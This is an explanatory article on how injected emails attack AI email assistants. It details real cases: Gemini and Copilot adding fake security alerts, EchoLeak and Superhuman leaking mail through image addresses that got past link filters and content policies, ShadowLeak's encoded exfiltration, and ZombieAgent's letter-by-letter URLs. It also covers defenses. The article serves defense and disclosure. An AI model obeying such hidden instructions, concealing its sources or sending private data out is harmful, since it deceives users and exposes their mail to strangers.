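# How much harm an injected email can do, from AI summarizers to assistants that send mail

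## What is an injected email, and why does the assistant's reach decide the harm?

An email assistant is an AI system that reads a person's mail and helps with it. Most run on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and continues it by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The simplest assistants summarize the inbox. Others search old messages, draft replies, tidy folders or send mail under the user's name. People usually call an assistant an agent once it takes several steps or actions by itself.

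A prompt injection is text that someone puts in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. An injected email carries such text, aimed at the recipient's assistant. The recipient may never see this text, because it can be white on a white background or in parts of the message's code that mail programs do not display.

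Criminals have started to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that on 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose messages contained both a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so its description does not show that such mail is common.

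### How a sender's text becomes an order

Old telephone networks carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller's whistle could act as a command to the network. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, uses this history to explain prompt injection. In the 1980s, a standard called Signaling System 7 moved the telephone network's commands to a separate channel, so callers could no longer issue them by whistling.

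A language model receives all its input through one channel, so when a user asks for a summary of today's mail, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails into one long text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that all of it gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the fragments of text that a model works on. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell who the instructions come from.

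Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as the name box on a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A database developer can send the command and the data separately, and the database engine will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", an older idea from computer security in which an outsider tricks a program into using privileges the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language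 models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fix them in the same way.

Developers already label the parts of the text to mark their own instructions as ranking above the user's messages, and they train models to respect the ranking. Because of this ranking, OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to keep untrusted text out of the top-ranked messages. The labels help, but training only makes the model tend to respect them and doesn't force it to. The same guidance warns that agents can still make mistakes or be tricked with these measures in place.

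Attackers have also moved away from blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people. One injected email, reported to OpenAI by outside researchers, read like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring project and told the assistant that it was already authorized to handle employee details. To catch a message like that, a filter would have to recognize a lie, often without the necessary context.

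Delivering an injected email takes no skill, because an inbox accepts mail from strangers and the assistant reads what arrives. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows only the victim's address and has not compromised the victim's device, password, mail server or assistant.

### What the stranger can and cannot change

The model can access the mailbox only through tools, which are operations that the assistant's software lets it call, such as searching mail or sending a message. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. A connector gives the assistant access to an account such as Gmail or Outlook and comes with a set of tools.

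Wu and colleagues write the situation of an email agent at step *t* as

*C*ₜ = ⟨*P*, *I*, *M*ₜ, Ω⟩

Here *P* stands for the developer's instructions, *I* for the user's current request, *M*ₜ for the mail content in view at that step, and Ω for the set of available tools. From this context the model infers what is going on in the mailbox, then picks either a mailbox operation or a safe fallback such as a refusal. The stranger can write only into *M*ₜ. Skilful wording can change which action the model picks, or lead it to run a search that pulls more private mail into *M* at the next step. But no wording can add a tool to Ω, so an assistant without a delete tool can't be persuaded to delete mail.

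The assistant's reach limits the harm an injected email can do. David C puts that limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. The actual harm may be smaller, since the model may refuse or fail to carry out the attack. The assistant's owner can work out the limit in advance from its permissions, whereas nobody can list every way to phrase a deceptive email. OpenAI similarly recommends designing systems so that manipulation has limited effects even when it succeeds. Email gives any attacker what OpenAI calls a source, a way to influence the system, but the attacker also needs a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

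A list of an assistant's tools can leave out some outbound channels, which are any routes by which data can reach an outsider. Loading a web address is one such route. When an assistant's answer includes an image from the web, the user's device requests the image from a server, and the address in that request can contain private data, even if the assistant never calls a send tool. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison (2025) describes, let an email leak data this way through link and image addresses.

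### Six capability levels

It helps to sort what assistants can do into six abilities:

1. **Summarize.** The user asks what came in overnight and gets a paragraph.
2. **Search.** The user asks for last week's invoice, and the assistant looks through the whole mailbox for it.
3. **Show or open links.** The answer includes a clickable link or a web image, or the assistant opens a page itself to check a delivery date.
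4. **Draft.** The assistant writes a reply and leaves it in the drafts folder.
5. **Change the account.** The assistant archives newsletters, deletes a message, or saves a note to its own memory for later conversations.
6. **Send.** The assistant answers a supplier or forwards a contract to a colleague.

Wu and colleagues use a similar list of five operations (output, search, draft, send and delete). Their list omits links, but EchoLeak is a good reason to include them.

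Products combine these abilities. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can send, reply to, forward, archive and trash mail in Gmail, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. Products also differ in whether a person has to approve each action. Of the 63 email applications that Wu and colleagues tested, 57 ran their mailbox operations without asking the user each time. The team found the applications on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, so the proportion may well differ among the largest vendors' products.

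The numbering does not rank assistants by danger, because a read-only assistant, one with no tool for changing the account or sending from it, can leak more than an assistant that writes drafts. Willison (2026) describes a case in which a user asked Superhuman AI, an email product, only to summarize recent mail. An injected email caused it to submit the content of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal and medical, to the attacker's Google Form. The data left through the address of a loaded image, a route the company has since closed. By contrast, if an assistant can write drafts but shows no web images and opens no links, a stranger might get it to copy private data into a draft, but the draft stays in the folder until somebody sends it.

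Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the blog of a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, points out that whether a tool for searching email is safe also depends on which other tools the agent has in that session. The post cites a demonstration that used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar connector and a tool for running code on the user's computer. Users often assemble such combinations themselves from several suppliers' tools, so no single supplier has reviewed the whole.

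### Three questions to ask of any assistant

Since the level alone settles so little, it is more useful to ask three things about a particular assistant.

- What can it read?
- Where can its output go?
- What can it do that cannot be undone?

What an assistant can read includes both the user's private material and any text that outsiders can put in front of it. An assistant that sees only the message on the screen can leak less than one that can search ten years of mail. Its output includes sent mail, but also links, images, web requests and the summary that the user reads and believes. A user can recover a message from the trash, but nobody can recall an email that has gone to a stranger or restore a message after permanent deletion.

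The Model Context Protocol has labels that roughly correspond to two of these questions. A tool's supplier can declare whether the tool modifies anything, whether the change is destructive, and whether the tool reaches external parties. In March 2026 there was no label for access to private data, though proposals for labels on trust and sensitivity were under discussion. The labels are only hints. A dishonest supplier can label a tool read-only when it deletes files, and under the standard, assistant software is supposed to distrust labels unless it has reason to trust the supplier. The permissions the account grants are a better guide to what a tool can do.

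### The lethal trifecta, and what it misses

The best-known test of this kind is Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry data out. If a system has all three, an attacker who controls some of the content can try to make the model collect private data and send it to them. Security people call this unauthorized transfer exfiltration.

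An ordinary inbox supplies two of the three ingredients, because it holds private data and accepts text from anybody. The test for an email assistant therefore depends mostly on what ways it has to send data out. Past fixes are consistent with this. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had found such vulnerabilities since 2023, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The fixes did not make the model immune to deception.

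The trifecta tests only for data theft, but an injected email can cause other harm. Barracuda's examples include an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarizing AI to add a false priority action, a change to the supplier's payment details. If an employee pays the wrong account, the attacker gets the money without any private document leaving the mailbox. An attacker who wants a message to disappear also doesn't need a way to send data out, only an assistant that can delete mail. Willison himself acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only exfiltration and leaves out other, nastier risks.

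Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. The rule covers deletion because deleting something changes state.

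Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developers could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or restrict its sending to trusted recipients and to drafts that a human has checked. An email assistant without access to private data would be of little use. Reading only trusted senders is more practical, but it depends on identifying senders correctly. The message that Barracuda analyzed had matching "From" and "To" addresses and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past reputation-based filters. The remaining option is to control what the assistant can do and where its output can go.

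Meta acknowledges that its rule also has a gap, since it does not cover misinformation in the agent's answer. Meta counts this among the lower-consequence outcomes, which seems doubtful when the misinformation is a false bank account number. The question about output covers this case if the user counts as one of the places the output goes.

### One mailbox, one email

A hypothetical case makes the levels easier to compare. Marta works in the accounts office of a mid-sized firm and uses an AI assistant for her mail. Her mailbox holds a payroll file with her colleagues' salaries and bank details, and a long thread with a supplier about an invoice due this week. Like most mailboxes, it also holds password-reset messages, in her case from several services she uses for work.

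Each of these is useful to an outsider in a different way. The payroll file is valuable if it leaks. The invoice thread is valuable if someone can change what Marta believes about it, even if the thread stays where it is. A fresh reset message can open an account elsewhere, which is partly why Wu and colleagues describe email as the root of trust for a person's digital identity.

A stranger who knows only Marta's address sends her an injected email. It passes the spam filter and looks like a routine business message that she has no reason to open. When she asks her assistant for help with the day's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message along with the rest and mistakes the text in it for an instruction. Marta's mailbox and the stranger's access to it stay the same from one level to the next, and only the assistant's abilities change.

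## What can an injected email do to an assistant that only summarizes?

An assistant that only summarizes email can't send, delete or open anything, but the user reads its summary and acts on it. If instructions in a stranger's email steer the model, the stranger has written part of what the user reads.

An injected email can make the assistant's summary include a false warning, change a payment detail, make a malicious message look urgent or omit the most important line. The harm occurs when the user relies on that summary and calls a number, pays an invoice or misses a deadline.

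### The false alert in Gemini

The best-known case concerns Gemini, Google's AI model, in Workspace, the company's office suite. On 10 July 2025 it came out through 0DIN, a program run by Mozilla that rewards people for reporting flaws in generative AI. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, describes the attack, which an unnamed researcher had submitted:

1. The attacker writes an ordinary email and hides an instruction for Gemini in its HTML, the code that controls how a message looks, using white lettering or a font size of zero.
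2. The email goes out through normal channels. It needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter finds only harmless prose.
3. The recipient opens it and clicks "Summarize this email".
4. Gemini works from the code and not from what Gmail displays, so it receives the hidden instruction along with the rest.
5. Gemini adds a security alert to the end of its summary. The alert claims that someone has compromised the recipient's Gmail password and gives a phone number to call.

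A recipient who calls the number reaches the attacker, who can then ask for the password. The visible email doesn't mention passwords, so the alert looks as if it came from Google.

The hidden text also carried a label that imitated an administrator's instruction. Figueroa thinks the label made Gemini give the text higher priority. That is plausible, since developers train models to rank some instructions above others, but he doesn't report comparing results with and without the label.

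0DIN rated the social impact as moderate, because an attacker can send the email in bulk but still needs the recipient to act. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* notes that Google had turned on email thread summaries by default for Workspace users.

Martin and Yeung had already reported this kind of attack to Google. In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (2024), they hid white text in an email and then asked Gemini about the message. Gemini responded with a warning about a compromised password and a lookalike web address for changing it. Google closed their report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". The label is accurate in a narrow sense, because Gemini had permission to read the email and write an answer, but a user could still give away their password by typing it into the lookalike site.

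By 2025 Google was treating such attacks as a security problem. A week after 0DIN's post, *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* (Johnivan, 2025) reported that neither Google nor 0DIN had seen a verified case of anyone using the trick on Gemini users. Google planned further safeguards for the coming months, and some it had already announced were not fully in place. Google does not appear to have announced a fix for this flaw, so the flaw's current status is unknown.

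### Google's protections for summaries

A month before the 0DIN post, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described several defenses. Separate machine-learning models, called classifiers, look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out. Extra text around the user's request instructs Gemini to stick to the task. The software does not load images from outside addresses, and it replaces suspicious links in a summary with a note that it has removed them. The link check would not have caught 0DIN's alert, which used a phone number. The classifiers might have, but Google was still rolling them out.

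According to Google's current guidance for administrators, Gemini checks messages before summarizing them and leaves out any in which it finds a malicious prompt. It then shows the user a notice that some content was excluded for security reasons. If all the messages are suspicious, Gemini blocks the answer and notifies the user that it has done so.

Leaving out the whole message is safer than trying to summarize only the legitimate part. But the classifier will sometimes flag a legitimate email by mistake, and the wording of the notice doesn't identify the missing message. A user who wants to know what Gemini skipped has to check the inbox.

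Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one can "solve" and move on from. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variants of them, and retrains its defenses on the results. It then simulates attacks on Gmail and other products, with and without each new defense. Gavish says that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates, so an outsider can't tell how often a false alert would still get through.

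### The same alert in Copilot

The problem also affects Microsoft's Copilot, which the security company Permiso tested in three places where a user can ask for a summary: the "Summarize" button in Outlook, the chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reports that Copilot refused when the email contained little besides a blunt instruction. With longer, more natural emails, the Outlook button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the attacker's text. The chat pane followed the attacker's instructions less readily, but still did so in some mail programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

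In Permiso's final demonstration, that text was an alert about a sign-in from an unrecognized device, with a link for securing the account. Permiso doesn't say how many times it ran each test, so the ranking of the three is only an impression. The tests do show that a user can't judge "Copilot" as one thing, because the same email may be harmless in one window and produce a false alert in another.

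Microsoft treated the reported behavior as a vulnerability. Permiso submitted its report on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced the behavior within five days. Microsoft finished patching the affected products on 11 March, then published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

### False facts and missing ones

A wrong number where the reader expects a number is harder to notice than a fake security alert, which stands out because it has nothing to do with the email above it.

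On 25 August 2026 the news site Dark Reading reported that hidden prompts could make AI assistants produce false email summaries, according to ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026), an AI-generated digest of security news. The digest names no researchers, but the subject and date match a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint, which is probably the research behind the report.

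For that test, described in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney connected Outlook to a small summarizing program that used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. He prepared two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One also contained 472 hidden characters, nearly half of everything the model received. The hidden text was an instruction to report different facts and not to mention the instruction. Gibney wrote down what would count as success, then ran each email through the program ten times.

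All ten summaries of the clean email gave the real deadline, 21 August. The ten summaries of the injected email instead gave a date in September and an invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one, and left out a name that every clean summary had included. No summary contained both the true and the false details, so the reader had no contradiction to notice.

Gibney's test establishes that hidden text can completely replace the facts in a summary and leave no trace for the reader, but ten successes in ten runs don't establish a success rate of 100 percent. He used one message and one model, and he deliberately built the program without any of the usual protections. He also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. Ten runs of the same email were therefore likely to agree whatever the result, so the last nine add little to the first.

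### What has turned up in real mail

The examples so far are all demonstrations, but the campaign that Barracuda described on 7 October 2026 used a real phishing email.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. It carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and opening it would lead to stolen login details or malware. Barracuda says that conventional security tools have a blind spot for such attachments. The email also contained a hidden instruction for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant could present it as legitimate or urgent in its summary, giving the attacker a second chance.

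Barracuda had an email with both parts, which is good evidence that someone is trying this. It doesn't show that any assistant followed the instruction or that any recipient was deceived. Without a figure from Barracuda, it also doesn't show that such emails are common.

The invoice email with false payment details is weaker evidence. Barracuda also lists it as a real-world example, along with a résumé containing a hidden request for a perfect score from an AI screening tool. But the magazine's account doesn't include where the invoice email was found or whether anyone paid, so it is best read as an illustration of what the technique could do. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had a similar weakness. It reported that the company's analysts had found emails with malicious prompts for assistants, but its example was a Copilot vulnerability that Microsoft had already fixed.

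Other companies have found plenty of hidden text in real phishing emails, but with a different purpose. For about three months from 9 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) saw a sharp rise in emails containing invisible characters of a kind also used to hide prompts. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that Microsoft found no instructions to AI assistants in a sample of these emails. The senders had put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognize those words.

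Sublime Security, an email security company, found phishing emails that contained a whole newsletter or romance novel in tiny type. The senders apparently hoped that an AI-based spam filter would read the innocent text and let the message through. Luke Wescott of Sublime says in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* that he saw "a few dozen" such cases in one week, but that "we did not see it work".

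A count of emails with hidden text would therefore greatly overstate the number of attacks on assistants. Criminals have at least begun to try such attacks, but nobody seems to have publicly identified a victim of a false summary.

### Do people trust a summary more than an email?

Much of the alarm about false summaries rests on the claim that people who have learned to be wary of email are less wary of a summary written by an AI. Andi Ahmeti, who found the Copilot flaw for Permiso, makes this claim in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026), and Permiso's own post contains much the same claim. Neither source includes data to support it.

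The claim may well be true, but no published study appears to have tested it. A proper test would show some people a false alert in an email and others the same alert in a summary, then compare how many act on it.

The nearest research is on phishing emails themselves. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate emails written by a language model. Across 35 of these emails, people were less suspicious when the sender seemed more credible, with a rank correlation of −0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. An alert in a summary panel gains credibility from appearing in a Google or Microsoft product, so people might be less suspicious of it too. But this is a guess, because it applies a finding about emails to summaries. Some users also distrust AI output in general, and a password alert at the end of a summary about a staff lunch may strike them as odd.

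Whether people trust a summary more than the email matters less when the injection changes a fact. Someone who reads in a summary that an invoice comes to €46,200 can be misled without trusting the summary more, because they read it instead of the email.

### Why approval does not help, and what does

Vendors often handle risky actions by having the assistant ask the user for confirmation. Gemini, for example, may ask before it deletes a calendar event. Such a check doesn't help with a summary, because the assistant only reads mail and writes an answer, as the user asked. The harmful act takes place later, on the user's phone or in the firm's banking software, which the assistant doesn't control.

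Approval can still work at that later point. Barracuda recommends that a person approve payments and changes to a supplier's details. This helps if the approver calls the supplier on a number already on file, but not if they only read the same summary.

The most obvious fix on the assistant's side is to remove hidden text before the model sees it, as Figueroa and Gibney both recommend. In Gibney's test, this would have left the model with the same email that the reader saw. Any developer of a summarizer should do it, but it won't be enough, because an injected email doesn't have to hide anything. The fake colleague's message that researchers reported to OpenAI would look normal to most people who opened it, and a person who relies on summaries may not open it at all.

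Showing the source of what a summary says helps against both visible and hidden instructions. Figueroa suggests separating the AI's words from quoted material and letting users see why each line is in the summary. If every amount linked to the sentence it came from, a reader who checked the €46,200 would see that it isn't in the email. The ordinary software around the model would have to create these links, since a deceived model could invent the source too.

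A summary could also name the sender next to each statement. A password alert would then appear as a claim from an unknown address rather than a notice from Google. The assistant would have to verify the sender before adding the label. Barracuda's sample looked like internal mail, so a label copied from the "From" line would have made it more convincing.

The easiest defense against fake alerts is to keep contact details out of summaries. Figueroa proposes a filter that scans the finished summary for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flags or removes them. This would have caught both the Gemini alert and the Copilot one. Users would have to open a message to get a genuine phone number, which is a small inconvenience. A developer could extend the filter to bank account numbers, but it would still miss a false date or amount.

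Omissions are the hardest to catch because they leave nothing in the summary for a filter to flag. Gibney recommends checking the summary against the original email. Software could do some of this by looking for dates and amounts missing from the summary, but every summary leaves things out, and the software would have to guess which of them the user needed.

### Marta's summary

An assistant that only summarizes can't leak Marta's payroll file or password-reset messages from her mailbox, as long as it answers in plain text without links or images. The supplier's invoice is still a problem.

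She asks for a summary of the day's mail, and the software gives the model the stranger's email together with the supplier's latest message. In hidden text, the stranger instructs the model to add an item saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. This goes further than the Gemini, Copilot and Forcepoint demonstrations, which each altered the summary of a single email. But the model receives both messages as one text, so an instruction in one can affect what it writes about the other.

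The supplier's thread still has the old account number, but Marta doesn't open it because the invoice is due this week and the summary seems clear. She logs in to the firm's bank and makes the payment herself.

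## How can mail leak from an assistant that cannot send?

An assistant with no send tool can still leak mail by putting private text in a web address, because whoever runs the server receives the full address when it is loaded. Unlike forwarding, this leaves no copy in the sent folder.

### How an address carries data

Suppose someone runs the made-up site `photos.example` and keeps a picture of a cat at `photos.example/cat.png`. Anybody can add a few words to the end of that address:

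`photos.example/cat.png?note=blue-teapot`

The part after the question mark is a parameter. Websites use parameters to receive information such as search terms and page numbers. This server ignores the parameter and returns the same cat. But web servers commonly log the addresses they receive, so the site's owner can open the log and read "blue-teapot".

In an attack, the model replaces "blue-teapot" with text from the mailbox. Many legitimate web addresses also contain information about the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car. ChatGPT may answer with a link to a car search page that has "London" in its web address, because it knows the user lives there. Clicking the link helps the user but also reveals to the site where they live. Software can't block every address that contains user information without also blocking useful links.

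### What makes the address load

An address in the model's output is only text until some software loads it. This can happen in three ways:

1. The user clicks a link in the answer.
2. The app that displays the answer loads an image from the address by itself.
3. The assistant opens the address with its own browsing tool.

The last two make zero-click attacks possible, in which the user clicks on nothing the attacker sent, though the user may still have to use the assistant. PromptArmor, a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can automatically load a linked page to preview it. If people talk to an assistant through such an app, a link in the assistant's reply can also leak data before anyone clicks.

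An attack that needs a click can present the link as something the user might want. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Heinzelmann and Port of the security firm ERNW, describes tests on Shortwave, an email program with an AI assistant. Shortwave showed no images in the assistant's answers, so the researchers used a link. In their injected email, they instructed the assistant to search the inbox for a message from Google's account service and put its text into a web address. The assistant did so, and its summary ended with what looked like a discount offer from Shortwave. Clicking the offer sent the message to the researchers.

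Because the assistant could search, the researchers could choose what to take, regardless of which email the user asked about. In a separate test, they had the assistant show a genuine Shortwave address as the text of a link that led to their own site.

### EchoLeak: four protections and one email

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, privately reported EchoLeak to Microsoft. The flaw later received the number CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, lists its severity as 9.3 (critical).

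Only an organization's staff can use its Copilot. But Copilot answers their questions by retrieving relevant material from their files, chats and mailbox, which includes mail from strangers. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs exploited this to cause a leak.

The team first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Copilot would retrieve an email about one subject only when the employee asked about that subject, so the team wrote a long email with sections on several subjects employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but he doesn't say how often.

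Microsoft's first protection was a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming material. It let through an email in which Aim Labs phrased the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

The second protection was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognized only the most common one. Aim Labs could use another to put a link with private data in its address into the answer, but the employee still had to click it.

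The team then replaced the link with an image so that the attack wouldn't need a click, and the filter missed the image for the same reason. The browser would normally load the image as soon as the answer appeared, but a third protection, the page's content security policy, blocked the request to the attacker's server. This policy limits where the browser may load things from, and it allowed images only from a list of domains, nearly all of them Microsoft's.

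Aim Labs then searched the list for a service that would contact the attacker's server on the browser's behalf. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams worked without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams fetched it from the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

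The fourth protection was that Copilot cites its sources, which could have led the employee to the strange email. The email included an instruction not to mention it, which Copilot followed. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study based on public material, the victim would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

The attack could reach anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far, the emails and files that Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance such as the user's name. The context held less than the whole account, but the attacker could have the model pick out the most sensitive item in it, and an employee who asked about a salary dispute would bring the salary documents into the context themselves.

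Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Outsiders can't check this, but it is plausible because Aim Labs kept the method private until the fix was in place.

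Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. The image trick is older. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it to OpenAI in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He also reported it to Microsoft, which responded in May 2023 by restricting the images that Bing Chat could load. Ravia still considers EchoLeak the first because, he says, earlier attacks required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or let the attacker take only limited data, whereas EchoLeak needed only an ordinary question about work.

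### Superhuman and the form that looked like an image

The email product Superhuman AI had a simpler gap in its list of domains. When a user asked for a summary, it submitted private mail to an attacker's Google Form. In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the assistant retrieves every email from the last hour, including the injected one, which the user has not opened.

Superhuman's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed them from `docs.google.com`. That domain also hosts Google Forms, and loading a form's address with a completed answer in it submits the form. The assistant put the text of the user's emails into such an address and presented the address as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the emails in the form's responses.

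In EchoLeak, the trusted service had to pass the request on to the attacker's server. Here Google stored the data itself, so the attacker didn't need a server. The policy allowed everything on Google's domain, although anyone can create a form there.

PromptArmor extracted the full contents of several emails in one answer, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test. The company also found that Superhuman's web search tool could open any address. An injected email could therefore get the assistant to open the attacker's address directly, bypassing the list of image domains.

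In a related product, Superhuman Go, the hostile text came from a website. A user viewing a page of customer reviews asked the assistant whether anything in their email would help them respond. One of the reviews contained a prompt injection. The assistant found an email with the company's quarterly finances and put the figures into the address of an image one pixel wide. So an assistant that also reads the web can leak mail even if a filter catches every injected email.

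PromptArmor reported the first problems on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first patch on Tuesday. More patches followed until 11 January 2026, the day before publication.

### ShadowLeak: the address that OpenAI's servers opened

The fake colleague's message about a restructuring project comes from ShadowLeak, an attack by the security company Radware on Deep Research. The text OpenAI published matches the email in Radware's *ShadowLeak*. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and writing a report. The user had connected Gmail to it and let it browse the web.

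In Radware's demonstration, the user asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read a genuine email from human resources containing the employee's name and address. It also read the attacker's email, which presented the attacker's site as a company lookup service. The agent put the employee's details into a URL on that site and opened it with its browsing tool.

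Radware needed several attempts to make this work. The agent refused a direct request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. It treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Later versions of the email sometimes got the agent to open the address, but often without the data. The version that worked told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly for security. Radware believes this made the data look like a harmless string of characters to the software checking the request.

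Radware reports that the attack worked 100 percent of the time in repeated tests, while OpenAI says the same attack worked 50 percent of the time. Neither company gives the number of attempts. They may have tested different versions of the email, since Radware sent an improved one a day after its first report and says that many variants worked. The user's request also suited the attack unusually well, because it told the assistant to check every source that might have information about the new employee.

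No image or link appeared on the user's screen. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser could not apply a content security policy to it, and an employer monitoring its own network would have seen only an ordinary connection to ChatGPT. OpenAI limited the addresses from which ChatGPT could show images, but Radware noticed no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

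Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and confirmed this on 3 September.

Shortwave had an optional browsing tool with the same weakness. Heinzelmann and Port got its assistant to search for a security email from Instagram and open a web address containing the email's text. The user only had to press a button for finding urgent mail. The tool was off by default, and Shortwave asked for confirmation before opening a page, but the user could skip later confirmations by selecting "Don't ask again". The researchers think many users would turn on the tool and select that option, but they have no figures. When they published in September 2025, Shortwave was still considering their suggestions for this tool.

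### How a fixed address can still spell out a secret

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing or adding to the web addresses it was given. ChatGPT could still open those addresses, but it could no longer insert an employee's name into them.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this. The attacker's email contains a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. To leak "blue teapot", the agent opens the address for *b*, then the one for *l*, and so on, until it has made eleven requests. It never changes an address, but the attacker can read the leaked text from the order of the requests.

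Requests don't always arrive in order, so Radware also used a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. A secret of *b* letters and digits then needs

26*b* + 10*b* = 36*b*

addresses, which comes to 360 for ten characters. A longer list can also make each request carry more. Choosing one address from a list of *N* conveys log₂ *N* bits of information. That is about 5.2 bits for a list of 36, while an address from a list of 1,000 can stand for any three digits. Two requests would then be enough for a six-digit login code, if they arrive in order.

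This makes the method slow for long documents but quick for codes, names and yes-or-no facts. The method could also help an attack spread. In one demonstration, Radware got ChatGPT to leak email addresses from the user's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same injected email to each address. This didn't require ChatGPT to have permission to send email.

Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. According to CCStartup's *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica article, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a public index or the user provided it.

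### SearchLeak starts with a link, not an injected email

A later Copilot flaw resembles EchoLeak, but the instruction is in a link rather than in an injected email that Copilot reads. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link to Copilot's search page on Microsoft's website. The address has a parameter for search terms, and Copilot followed whatever instructions it found there. An attacker could send the link by email, Teams or WhatsApp, but Copilot did nothing until the victim clicked it.

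The instruction had Copilot search the victim's mail and put a message's subject line into an image address. In Taler's example, the subject line contained a security code. Microsoft made images in Copilot's answers harmless only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the protection took effect.

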